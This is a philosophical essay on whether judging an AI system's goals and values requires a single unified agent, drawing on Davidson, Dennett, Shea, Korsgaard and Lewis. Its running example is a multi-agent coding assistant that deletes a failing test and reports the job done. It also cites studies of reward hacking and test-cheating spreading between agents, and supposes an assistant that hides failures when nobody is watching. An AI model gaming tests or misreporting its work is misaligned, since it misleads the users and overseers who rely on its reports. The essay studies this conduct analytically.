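# Is the existence of a unified AI agent a precondition for assessing its goals and values?

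## Goals, agents and the kinds of unity at issue

Assessing an AI system's goals and values means working out, from its behaviour or internal workings, which outcomes it pursues and what it would give up to get them. Developers do this before they release a model, and safety researchers do it to find out whether a system might act against the people who rely on it. Talking about "its" goals seems to assume that a single agent has them. That assumption is harder to make for many current systems, because one product can consist of several language models, or several copies of one model, each with its own instructions and tasks.

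Suppose a coding assistant has three parts: a planner that breaks the user's request into steps, a coder that writes the program, and a reviewer that checks the result. The user asks for a bug fix, and one automated test keeps failing. The coder deletes the test, the reviewer sees no failing tests and approves the change, and the planner reports the job as done. Later the user notices the missing test and asks what the assistant wanted.

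The coder's goal may have been to get a clean test run by any means. Or the planner may have written "make every test pass", and the coder faithfully followed a bad instruction. The same model may fill all three roles and have a habit, learned in training, of satisfying tests instead of solving problems. The deletion may also have been a mistake that served no goal. Which of these is true determines whether the repair is a better prompt for the planner, a stricter reviewer, or more training for the model.

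The case is invented, but both the cheating and the three-part design are ordinary. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, lists modifying or deleting tests among the known forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in training without completing the intended task. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a system in which a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running program and grades it. In early runs the evaluator found real faults but explained them away and approved the work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an agent that has learned to cheat its tests can pass the habit to other agents through plans, code and shared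 memory.

### Goals, values and agents

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about across changes in circumstances. Everything a system does has effects, but only some of them are goals. To distinguish goals from other effects, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes asking whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

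Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it heads with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the probabilities for the cheese's location are reversed, these two figures swap. Once the mouse has learned this over repeated trials, it will start heading left if it is after cheese. If it still heads right, it was only getting cheese as a side effect.

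The same question can clarify why the assistant deleted the test. Suppose someone makes the test file read-only and runs the assistant again. If its goal was a clean test run, it should look for another way to get one. It could add special handling for the exact inputs that the test uses, or an early exit that reports success, both of which *Coding or Cheating?* describes. If it was clearing out old files and the test happened to be among them, it should otherwise behave as before. A few dozen variations might settle the matter, though one rerun would not.

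What this test can show depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If a heater is rewired so that it cools, the thermostat attached to it behaves as before, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat plus its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most products of reinforcement learning (training by reward) the same way, because the finished policy no longer changes. Present-day coding models are a less clear case. Their parameters are also frozen, but they read error messages and change course within a conversation, so much of the adjustment happens after training.

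The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, defines goals in similar terms, as states that a system aims for in many kinds of situation and maintains under disturbance. For Dung, "aims for" means only that attributing the goal helps someone to predict, understand or control the behaviour. A pocket calculator has no goals on this account, since nobody predicts it better by supposing that it is trying to get sums right. A chess program has some, since supposing that it is trying to capture the queen can help an opponent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also requires goals to be internal states that push behaviour toward particular ends. Neither definition requires feeling. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, uses "want" in a purely behaviourist sense, and the user with the missing test can do the same.

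Values are standing dispositions to rank outcomes or actions. They shape which goals a system takes up and how it trades them off. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that the people who operate today's AI systems mostly set the goals, which is why the difference between goals and values matters for AI. The user of the coding assistant gave it the goal of fixing the bug but didn't specify how to rank honesty against completion. Whether the assistant leaves a failing test in place and admits it, or hides the failure to finish sooner, depends on how it ranks the two.

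Philosophers use "agent" more strictly than software engineers do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an agent in the philosophical sense as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Software engineers use the word for almost any language model that can take actions through software. The coding assistant contains three agents in the engineers' sense, but it might contain three, one or none in the philosophical sense. Chai and Railton prefer to place systems on seven scales, including representation, planning, learning and autonomy, and they allow that an organised group of agents can also be an agent itself. Here, "agent" has the basic sense of a system that acts in pursuit of goals, which leaves open how many agents a given product contains.

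### How a language model becomes an agent

At the lowest level, a language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. Given some text, a computer uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. That process alone produces only more text. A prompt at the start gives the model a role ("you review code for errors"). Everything that follows, including the user's messages and the model's replies, is added to the context, which is the text the model can take into account at once. A conversation instance is the model running on one such conversation, and one set of weights can support a very large number of instances at the same time.

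Action comes from the software around the model, which engineers call a harness. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the harness executes it and puts the result back into the context. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter they have since revised, list a harness's other jobs: it keeps track of memory, runs the loop of decisions, recovers from errors and enforces security limits. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (*Beyond AI as Assistants*, 2026) compresses the arrangement into a triple of language model, context and tools. Each action *a* at step *t* is then a draw from a probability distribution,

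*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *G*, *T*, *C*ₜ₋₁),

where *G* is the high-level goal of the task, *T* the available tools and *C*ₜ₋₁ the context before that step. It is worth noticing where the goal sits. *G* is one of the inputs, while whatever tendencies the model brings from training are part of π, and nothing in the formula guarantees that those tendencies serve *G*.

The harness gives a model memory beyond one conversation by letting it read and write files or databases. Sub-agents are further conversation instances that a model or its harness starts, each with its own prompt. The planner, coder and reviewer could be one set of weights under three prompts, or three models from three companies. Either way, they form a composite agent, one put together from parts that were built or prompted separately. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that prompts alone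 held many such systems together, and predicted that joint training would replace this approach.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 agents running on the same model, one lead and 999 helpers, reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own isolated virtual machine. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database.

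### Unity across parts, over time and across copies

A unified agent is a system whose parts, at one time and over time, work toward goals that it trades off consistently. Systems like the ones above can fail to meet different parts of this definition.

Unity across parts concerns whether the planner, the coder and the reviewer work toward the same goal during one job. Boer and Sileno compare such systems to a firm, which looks like a single actor with aims from outside and like an arrangement of roles from inside. A harness can hide many components behind one interface, so the single name that the coding assistant's user sees on the screen is weak evidence of this unity.

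Unity over time concerns whether the system that finishes a job still has the goals of the system that began it. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes this continuity, the preservation of beliefs, intentions and dispositions, one of five criteria for being a digital agent. Engineers face the problem whenever a context fills up. An Anthropic engineer distinguishes compaction, which summarises the earlier conversation so that "the same agent" can keep going, from a reset, which clears the context and starts "a fresh agent" with a handover note. A philosopher might dispute both of these working labels, but the difference had practical effects. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up work early as it neared what it treated as its context limit, and resets fixed this but compaction did not. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of criteria and tests, includes a graded scale for how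 well a goal lasts. Near the bottom are systems that can restate a goal but are easily diverted from it. Above them are systems that hold a goal within one context, followed by systems that hold it through distractions.

Unity across copies has no close human parallel. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) asks whether copies of a model's weights would be separate individuals or the same one, and how to classify a copy that has had a little extra training. Ward doubts that these questions have determinate answers. Copies can still have different goals in the everyday sense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems* (2026) reports that researchers told three instances of the same model, with identical weights, to rewrite one shared program in three different programming languages, so the assignments could not all succeed. At the outset, no instance knew that the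 others existed.

### Coherence and integration

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one set of goals and do not undermine each other. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both food and status among friends. The guest can weigh these in many ways, but a guest who gives up food for status at one moment and status for food the next will end up with little of either. Shea adds that substantial incoherence is normal in people, so the standard cannot be perfect coherence.

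Integration is causal connection between parts, through shared memory, signals or control. It often produces coherence. Martin reports that in earlier attempts at the Fermat proof, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating well, and that a platform with a shared map of proved and unproved statements solved the problem. But integration and coherence can each exist without the other. The three instances with the rewriting job were connected because they worked on the same machine, but their assignments set them against each other. Conversely, two conversations that exchange no information may show the same priorities because the same weights produce both.

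Connecting the parts of a composite agent more closely can also make it worse at its job. Boer and Sileno argue that a reviewer which runs on the same model as the coder and reads the same text will treat the work as its own and defend it, so a useful reviewer has to see less than the coder does. And if test-cheating spreads from coder to planner to reviewer in the way Hu and colleagues describe, the parts become more coherent with one another, but around a goal nobody intended.

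### What "precondition" could mean

The claim that assessing goals and values requires a unified agent can be read in three ways, and people who argue about it do not always read it the same way.

On the conceptual reading, it makes no sense to attribute goals to something without unity, just as it makes no sense to ask what a traffic jam hopes for. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* leans towards this reading, holding that consistency over time is part of what it is to have preferences that matter. Shea finds that coherence is already a requirement of accounts that infer goals from patterns of behaviour, but not of accounts that look for real internal representations of goals.

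On the evidential reading, no test result generalises without unity. Ward notes that language models may adapt for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as incidental details of a prompt's wording. If the coder deletes tests under one phrasing and leaves them alone under another, a laboratory evaluation in which it deletes none gives a developer little reason to trust it at work.

On the practical reading, without a unified agent there is nothing to correct. *How to Count AIs* treats identifying AIs as a problem the law must solve before it can hold them liable, and proposes a legal form, the "A-corp", to solve it. Engineers also have to identify what to correct. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers intend, and inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective the trained system pursues. Rewarding a system for passing tests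 when the designers wanted working software is an outer failure, which engineers can fix by changing the reward. Fixing an inner failure requires changing whatever is pursuing the wrong objective, which in the coding assistant might be the shared weights, one prompt, or the way the parts hand work to one another.

Someone can accept one reading and reject the others. The claim "In that conversation, the coder wanted the tests to pass" may be meaningful without supporting any prediction about a later conversation. A tendency may also be predictable across thousands of conversations even if no single component produces it.

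One of the three main answers is that an assessor must show that a system's choices are coherent before asking what the system values, because otherwise the question has no definite subject.

A rival answer is that assessors can identify goals without a unified agent. On this view, one part of a system, a single conversation or a recurring pattern of behaviour can be organised toward an outcome, and that is enough for assessors to test and correct it.

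The remaining answer is that identifying the agent is part of assessing its goals and values. Experiments that show what a system's behaviour adjusts to also help show which collection of parts does the adjusting, so investigators answer the two questions together.

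## The case that coherence must come first

People find out what someone wants by looking for beliefs and desires that would make that person's behaviour reasonable. A man who opens the fridge, finds no milk and puts on his coat probably wants milk and believes that a shop is open. If he then takes the coat off and pours his coffee down the sink, his behaviour is harder to explain, but people keep looking for an explanation. The view that coherence must come first holds that if no set of beliefs and desires makes sense of what a system does, nothing supports the claim that it wants one thing rather than another.

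### Desires come in patterns

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, that nobody can assign beliefs or desires one at a time, because each gets its content from its relations to the others. For example, the coding assistant that deletes a failing test may want a clean test run even if the software doesn't work, or it may want working software and believe that the test is out of date. Both would explain the deletion, so an observer can't infer the desire without knowing the belief, or the belief without knowing the desire.

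Davidson credits the solution to Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, who described it in 1926. The experimenter first looks for an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose one bet pays $1,000 if it rains and delivers a kick if it doesn't, and another bet swaps the two. A person who is indifferent between the bets must think rain has a probability of one half. The experimenter can then use even gambles to measure values. If the person ranks an outcome equal to an even gamble between a good prize and a bad one, its value is halfway between theirs. Once the values are known, choices between other bets reveal the person's other probabilities. But the method works only if the person's choices are consistent. If the person is indifferent when the stakes are money and kicks but not when they are holidays and parking fines, rain has no definite probability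 for that person, and the experimenter can't start measuring.

Measuring length has the same kind of requirement. "Longer than" has to be transitive: if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If somebody compared three rods and found the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect the comparison or decide that the rods were bending, rather than conclude that their lengths were circular. Davidson thinks that preferences work in much the same way, so crediting people with a good deal of consistency is more than politeness. We can call someone confused only if enough of their thinking makes sense for the confusion to show, since "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about".

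The philosopher Daniel Dennett derived a similar requirement from how we predict behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the system makes mistakes. If an observer can reliably predict much of a system's behaviour this way, the system has beliefs and desires, and for Dennett there is nothing more to having them. Philosophers call such views interpretationism. Their implications for a language model depend on which entity the observer is trying to predict.

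We can use an agent's beliefs and desires to predict its behavior only if we assume it is rational. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at another. We predict that it will go to the cheese. But the mouse's belief that there is a cat on the left and its desire to avoid cats predict nothing unless it puts the two together. If we allow that it might do something utterly stupid given what it believes, we can no longer predict what it will do. Sometimes a person is so unpredictable that others stop using beliefs and desires to predict their behavior. Dennett describes an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant no longer asks what the patient wants and relies on known patterns of response, much as one does with a machine.

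In milder cases, such as self-deception, Dennett holds that there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has, just as there is no correct wiring diagram for a half-melted amplifier. This is the strongest argument for the coherence-first view. It means that when a system's behaviour fits no set of goals, there are no goals to find, and closer inspection or longer testing wouldn't reveal any.

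### A cycle that no numbers fit

Decision theorists state the requirement in terms of preferences between options. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent considers one at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent considers *x* at least as good as *y* and *y* at least as good as *z*, it also considers *x* at least as good as *z*. A utility function *u* represents the preferences if it gives every option a number such that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent considers *x* at least as good as *y*.

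The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so a utility function can represent only complete and transitive preferences. For a finite list of options, these two conditions also guarantee that a utility function exists. To prove this, we can score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, transitivity makes *x* at least as good as everything that *y* is at least as good as, so *x* cannot score lower. If *x* is strictly better, its count also includes *x* itself, which *y*'s count does not, so *x* scores higher.

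Now suppose that the coding assistant can do one of three things about its failing test:

- A: report honestly that the test still fails;
- B: work on the bug for another hour;
- C: delete the test.

If a system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no utility function can represent its choices. The function would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which would make *u*(A) greater than itself.

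The cycle also wastes the assistant's computing time. Suppose it is about to delete the test, and each change of plan uses a minute of computing. It prefers another hour's work to deletion, so it spends a minute switching to B. It prefers an honest report to the hour's work, so it spends another switching to A. It prefers deletion to the honest report, so it spends a third returning to its original plan. Davidson makes the same point about bets, arguing that somebody can always arrange a set of wagers on which a person with irrational preferences loses, by that person's own standards, whatever happens. *Why Subagents?* describes a family of such results, according to which, roughly, a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. The results differ in how they treat incomplete preferences, where an agent ranks neither of two outcomes above the other.

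For an assessor, the main problem with the cycle is not the assistant's losses but that the findings depend on which choices are tested. An assessor who offers only the choice between A and C will report that the assistant values finishing over honesty. One who offers only the other two choices will infer the opposite. Both reports would accurately describe the choices they were based on, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't give a reason to prefer one over the other.

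Real cycles are hard to establish, though, as Davidson found when he spent several years testing decision theory on people. In one experiment, he and Merrill Carlsmith had subjects choose between every pair in a small set of alternatives, and repeated this over a series of sessions. The alternatives were complicated enough that subjects couldn't remember their earlier answers, and nobody got any payoff until the end. Cycles were common at first but gradually disappeared, and after six sessions all the subjects were close to perfectly consistent. When Davidson pooled each person's choices across sessions and treated the option chosen more often in each pair as the real preference, he found almost no inconsistencies. The subjects seemed to have had consistent values from the start and to have become better at expressing them.

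So a few cyclic choices may be noise around a stable ranking, and anyone who asks a model each question only once could mistake that noise for a real cycle. The experiment also showed that making a choice changes later choices, so a subject whose choices form a cycle may have changed their mind partway through. An experimenter can avoid this with a language model by asking each question in a fresh conversation, since the weights don't change in between. But then each of the three choices in a cycle comes from a different conversation instance, and no single instance has contradicted itself. The result is a cycle only if the chooser is the model rather than the instance.

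Davidson reports a further complication from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Almost all of their subjects preferred $400 for certain to an even chance of $1,000. Almost all also preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a one-in-five chance of $400. If *v* is the value of a sum and getting nothing is worth zero, the first choice requires *v*(400) > ½ *v*(1,000). The second requires ⅒ *v*(1,000) > ⅕ *v*(400), or ½ *v*(1,000) > *v*(400), so no values satisfy both.

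But perhaps getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain $400. Suppose that values equal dollars and that this regret counts as a loss of $300. The even chance of $1,000 is then worth ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 300 = 350, which is less than 400, so the contradiction disappears. Tversky concluded that without any constraints, "the consequences can always be interpreted so as to satisfy the axioms".

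If an ingenious interpreter can always find some set of desires that fits, no behaviour ever fails the test, which seems to be a problem for the coherence-first view. Dennett's lectern example suggests the reply that a set of desires has to predict something we didn't already know. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would predict its behaviour perfectly. But we already knew that it would stay put, and we made up the desire to match. Similarly, the assistant's cycle might disappear if we said that it minds admitting failure, so that deletion is worth more to it when it would otherwise have to admit one. We should believe that interpretation if the assistant also hides failures in other jobs where it would otherwise have to admit them. If the interpretation explains only the three choices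 it was made up to explain, we have no more reason to believe it than to believe that the lectern wants to stay put.

### Shea's argument for unity of purpose

Many researchers would rather look inside a system for states that represent its goals than infer the goals from its behaviour. They hold some version of representational realism, the view that a system has goals only if internal states represent them and play the right causal role. On this view, a system may have goals even if researchers find no pattern in its behaviour. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that these researchers need a coherence requirement too, and that they have mostly left it out.

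The case begins with accounts of agency based on behaviour alone, which describe what Shea calls "outcome-directedness". On these accounts, representing a goal just means showing a certain pattern of behaviour, which requires the behaviour to be coherent. So anyone who adopts such an account already assumes some coherence, whether or not they mention it.

Realist accounts of goal-directedness identify each goal by what a particular internal state is and does. On Zina Ward's recent account (*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, 2026), for example, a state represents a goal only if it plays a specific part in causing some outcome, and that part isn't tied to any one behaviour. One can check this for a single state without asking what other goals the system has, so a system could meet this condition for each of a dozen goals that constantly defeat one another.

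Without disputing realists' view of representation, Shea argues that agents characteristically have ways of keeping their goals from defeating one another, and that an account of agency should include them. Systems need these more as they get more sophisticated. A thermostat with one setting can't work against itself, but a system that has many goals, and can plan several routes to each, has many opportunities to undo with one action what it was trying to achieve with another.

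The guest at the buffet, torn between food and status, shows how this can happen even when each decision is well calculated. Suppose that a third helping brings 1 unit of food and costs 3 units of status. A little later, the guest makes a show of refusing the main course, which brings 1 unit of status and costs 3 of food. The guest ends up 2 units down on both. Taking the helping makes sense only if a unit of food matters more than three times as much as a unit of status, and refusing the main course makes sense only if the reverse is true, so no fixed weights justify both choices. Yet each time, the guest may have had a real internal representation of both goals and may have calculated correctly from the weights they held then. On a realist account that considered only the representations and the calculations, nothing would be missing.

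The missing element was what Shea calls a coherence mechanism, meaning whatever keeps the trade-offs between goals fairly stable. He expects engineers to provide such mechanisms through the system's design or through training. In the coding assistant, a written list of priorities that the planner, coder and reviewer all have to consult would be a designed mechanism. Training all three on the same judgements about when to admit failure might have a similar effect. More sophisticated ways of pursuing goals also bring some coherence. For instance, a guest who plans the whole evening is more likely to notice that the two decisions cancel out.

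Biologists work with a similar requirement. They sometimes explain an evolved trait by treating the organism as if it were a rational agent. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the example of saying that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. According to a review of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha concludes that this way of thinking works only where there is "unity of purpose". Organisms usually have it because their traits contribute to a single end, fitness. Genes and groups have it less reliably.

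Shea complains that work on AI rarely makes the coherence requirement explicit. Dung, for example, scores artificial agency on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons, but doesn't list coherence separately. Dung's account probably still requires some coherence, since it ties goals to what helps an observer predict behaviour. FIT-Eval, one of the protocols collected in *Defining AI Agents*, does score coherence separately, on a scale from partial coherence to robust coherence in complex or multi-stage tasks.

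Scales of this kind suit Shea's position because he treats coherence as a matter of degree. A system becomes more of an agent as its coherence mechanisms become more sophisticated. His conclusion is therefore weaker than the claim that coherence must come first, and the paper's title refers only to "some" unity. If coherence is one of several dimensions of agency, a system with little of it is less of an agent, but there is no obvious point on the scale below which asking about its goals stops making sense.

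A realist might not grant even this much. Shea shows that an incoherent system will be bad at getting what it wants, but calling it less of an agent for that reason takes a further argument. A firm whose departments undo each other's work is still a firm, and each department may pursue its own aim with great skill. I doubt Shea's argument rules out describing an incoherent system the same way. The argument does establish that an assessor can't tell from a list of a system's represented goals, however accurate, what the system will do when two of them conflict.

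### One body or many copies

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Christine Korsgaard argues that people have no choice but to achieve coherence. She was replying to Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who denied that any deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard accepts this for the sake of argument, but says that an agent's unity has practical grounds.

Christine Korsgaard imagines a person whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The halves disagree about what to do, and each sends its own orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body try to do different things, and neither half gets anywhere until they agree. Korsgaard argues that the rest of us are in the same position with our conflicting desires, because "you must act, and you have only one body with which to act". Her second argument is about how people deliberate.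 Someone deciding between two desires looks for a reason to act on one of them, rather than waiting to see which is stronger, and so has to identify with some principle for choosing.

The part of this argument about the body mostly does not carry over to a system that can act through many copies at once. If a thousand instances of one model run on separate machines, as in the Fermat experiment, half of them can delete failing tests while the other half leave the tests alone. Neither half blocks the other, so nothing forces the instances to agree on one course of action, even though they share all their weights.

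Instances have to settle their conflicts when they share something that can be in only one state. Anthropic's three instances with conflicting rewriting jobs, for example, shared a single program. A common database in which agents claim tasks has a similar effect if it lets only one agent hold each task. So does a single conversation, because everything the model writes goes into one text and affects what comes next. The pressure toward unity comes from these shared objects rather than from shared weights, which may make agreement easier but don't create a need for it.

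Korsgaard writes that individual human bodies might not be the basic kind of agent if our technology were different, and that there are already agents of different sizes. She compares a nation, which is a group with a shared history, with a state, which exists once the group has adopted a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions. A thousand copies of a model resemble a nation in this sense. They would become something like a state if they had a procedure for deciding which of them prevails. Carol Rovane goes further in *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014) and holds that a whole group can have the same kind of rational unity as an individual. In her view, this unity always takes effort and will, both in groups and in individuals.

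Having one body also guarantees only that actions happen one at a time, not that the choices behind them are consistent. Two halves of a brain that settled disagreements by tossing a coin would never paralyse the body, but they could still choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Korsgaard recognises that the body could be "a series of agents", each unified for a moment, but replies that most of what matters to people takes time. Careers and friendships need the person who begins them to stay committed to them. This part of the argument carries over better to AI, since a coding job that runs for days also fails if each new instance drops the last one's plan. But it applies only to agents with long projects, and the user may be the only one who cares whether the project gets finished.

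Not everyone accepts that practical needs can settle questions about identity. In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Anomaly (2008) considers Kantian replies to Parfit, like Korsgaard's, to be failures. The dispute matters less for assessing AI than for people, because an engineer can usually see which resources the copies share and whether they have a procedure for settling conflicts over them.

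### How much coherence, and coherence of what

Human beings are the obvious difficulty for any strict version of the view. Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* points to a growing body of experiments on human reasoning and says that much of it would have appalled Aristotle, who thought that man was a rational animal. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* says that neither humans nor other animals are strongly coherent in the way an expected utility maximiser would be, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce such systems either. Yet people plainly want things, and their friends can often say what those things are. If the precondition were a complete and transitive ranking of everything, no person would meet it, so it would be odd to demand it of a coding assistant.

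Davidson and Dennett can both accept this, because neither asks for perfection. Davidson remarks that even the looniest action has its reason. We have to be able to say what someone's reasons are before we can call them bad, so a person must make some sense to us before we can call them irrational. How much sense is required is vague, and it needn't be spread evenly. Suppose the assistant deletes tests under one wording of a request and protects them under another, but under both wordings it reads error messages, writes code that runs and stays on the subject of the bug. That shared behavior is plenty of background for attributing goals to it and for saying exactly where they become unstable.

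It is less clear that these arguments support the word "first". A developer who took it literally would test an assistant for consistency and ask about its goals only if it passed. On Davidson's account, however, we find coherence while working out beliefs and desires, by trying an interpretation and revising it when it fits badly. As the $400 gamble showed, we cannot check whether choices fit one set of goals without some hypothesis about what the options mean to the chooser. Coherence may be necessary for having goals, yet impossible to establish before asking what those goals are.

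The arguments also don't show that the parts of a system have to be connected. Transitivity is a condition on choices, whatever produces them. *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, an essay that treats agents as coalitions of smaller ones, counts an agent as coherent to the extent that subagents who disagree can still act as a working coalition. Coalitions usually manage this by communicating. But if training had given a planner and a coder the same priorities, their choices could fit one ranking without the two ever exchanging a message.

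The arguments don't require one persisting thing, either. Davidson notes that Ramsey's theory describes a person's dispositions at one moment and predicts nothing about later choices unless beliefs and values stay the same. Prediction therefore needs the pattern to last, but Dennett's example of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors suggests that the pattern can outlast whoever carries it. The broker could have placed the order in countless ways, or a different person could have placed it, without changing what the market did next. Similarly, a company could replace the model behind its planner halfway through a job, and every prediction based on the old model's priorities would still hold if the new one shared them. Korsgaard is willing to say something similar about persons. She discusses Thomas Nagel's idea of a society that copies each of its members into new matter once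 a year after the age of thirty, and she counts each series of copies as one person because it could carry out unified plans.

The case for coherence is therefore much stronger for values than for goals. Values rank outcomes, and a ranking that reverses whenever the question changes is hardly a ranking. A system can pursue a goal without having a stable ranking. Suppose the coder deletes every test that blocks it and the reviewer restores every test it finds missing. Nobody could tell from the assistant's behaviour how the assistant as a whole ranks honesty against completion, but an engineer could still use the read-only test file to find out what goal the coder is pursuing.

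## The case that goals can be assessed without a unified agent

The engineer with the read-only test file can find out what goal the coder has without knowing whether the planner and the reviewer share it. People routinely assess each other's goals in this way. Suppose a woman who is trying to give up smoking buys a packet of cigarettes and throws it away an hour later. Her friends conclude that she wants two conflicting things, and they can predict fairly well what she will do outside a tobacconist's and after seeing her doctor. Four independent arguments support treating AI systems in the same way.

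### Goals as internal states

A representational realist would say that the smoker's craving is a brain state that represents smoking and pushes her toward it. Her resolve to stop is another state, with different content and effects. An investigator would find out whether the craving exists by examining what that state represents and does, without considering the resolve. A coding model could likewise have an internal state that represents a clean test run and steers its edits toward one, whatever else the model tends to pursue. Shea wants to add a coherence requirement to accounts of agency, but agrees that realism about representation doesn't include one.

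There is some reason to expect such states in language models. They learn from documents that people wrote for a purpose, and knowing what an author wanted helps to predict the next word. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model can infer the goals of a text's likely author, and that its representation of those goals can shape what it writes next.

One objection is that representing a goal is different from having it, since a detective can reconstruct a burglar's plan without wanting the jewels. Realists can answer that the difference lies in what the representation does. The burglar uses the plan to carry out the theft, while the detective uses it to prevent the theft. If a model's representation of an author's aim makes the model's own output serve that aim, then the model is more like the burglar. Researchers therefore have to find a representation of a goal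 inside the model and also show that it steers the model's behaviour toward that goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through a grid of open squares and walls to a goal square. The model's prompt contained the whole grid. They then trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict what each square contained from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe got about 70% of squares right. It tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true location, even on the largest grids.

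On average, about 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe had decoded. Someone who watched only the behaviour would have counted those moves against the claim that the model was trying to reach the goal. Given the decoded map, they look like attempts to reach the goal by a model that had a poor sense of where the goal was.

In a second experiment, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If they are right, the model resembles the smoker in having two conflicting influences on its behavior, and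 researchers could describe each one without first working out how the two fit together.

It is less clear whether the decoded map affects the model's moves. The researchers tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer at the kind of position where the probe had read the map had no effect on the moves. They changed only when every layer was replaced at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. But replacing every layer at the text of the grid is much like showing the model another grid, so it doesn't reveal which state was responsible. The map is also closer to a belief than to a desire, since it marks where the goal square is, while the instruction to go there came from the prompt. The realist argument explains how a model could have a goal that fits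 nothing else about it, but the grid experiment hasn't yet found a state that meets the realist's condition.

### Two maps of Princeton

The philosopher David Lewis once held three beliefs about the town of Princeton that could not all be true. As Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, tells it, he thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't believe the absurd conjunction of all three. His beliefs were in fragments, and different fragments "came into action in different situations", so the whole set never appeared at once. (Both in fact run roughly northeast–southwest.)

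Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how a person with these beliefs would behave. On Nassau Street, he points across the street when someone asks him the way north. On the train, he points along the tracks. To get from one to the other, he sets off at a right angle. Egan points out that describing him as having a single, inconsistent set of beliefs predicts the wrong behaviour, or none at all. Nobody knows how a person would walk around a town that they believed to be geometrically impossible, and Lewis didn't give up or pick directions at random. He acted sensibly, using one consistent map on Nassau Street and another on the train. Egan, borrowing an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, compares such a person's beliefs to an atlas. A full description has to include each map and the circumstances in which the person uses it.

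Lewis and Egan write about belief, but desires can have the same structure. Each page of the atlas would then hold a ranking of outcomes instead of a street plan. Take the assistant whose choices about its failing test formed a cycle. Suppose that when a user was asking questions, it chose an honest report over more work, and more work over deletion. Suppose also that in overnight runs with nobody watching, it chose deletion over an honest report. Two rankings would then fit its choices, one for conversations with a user and one for working alone.

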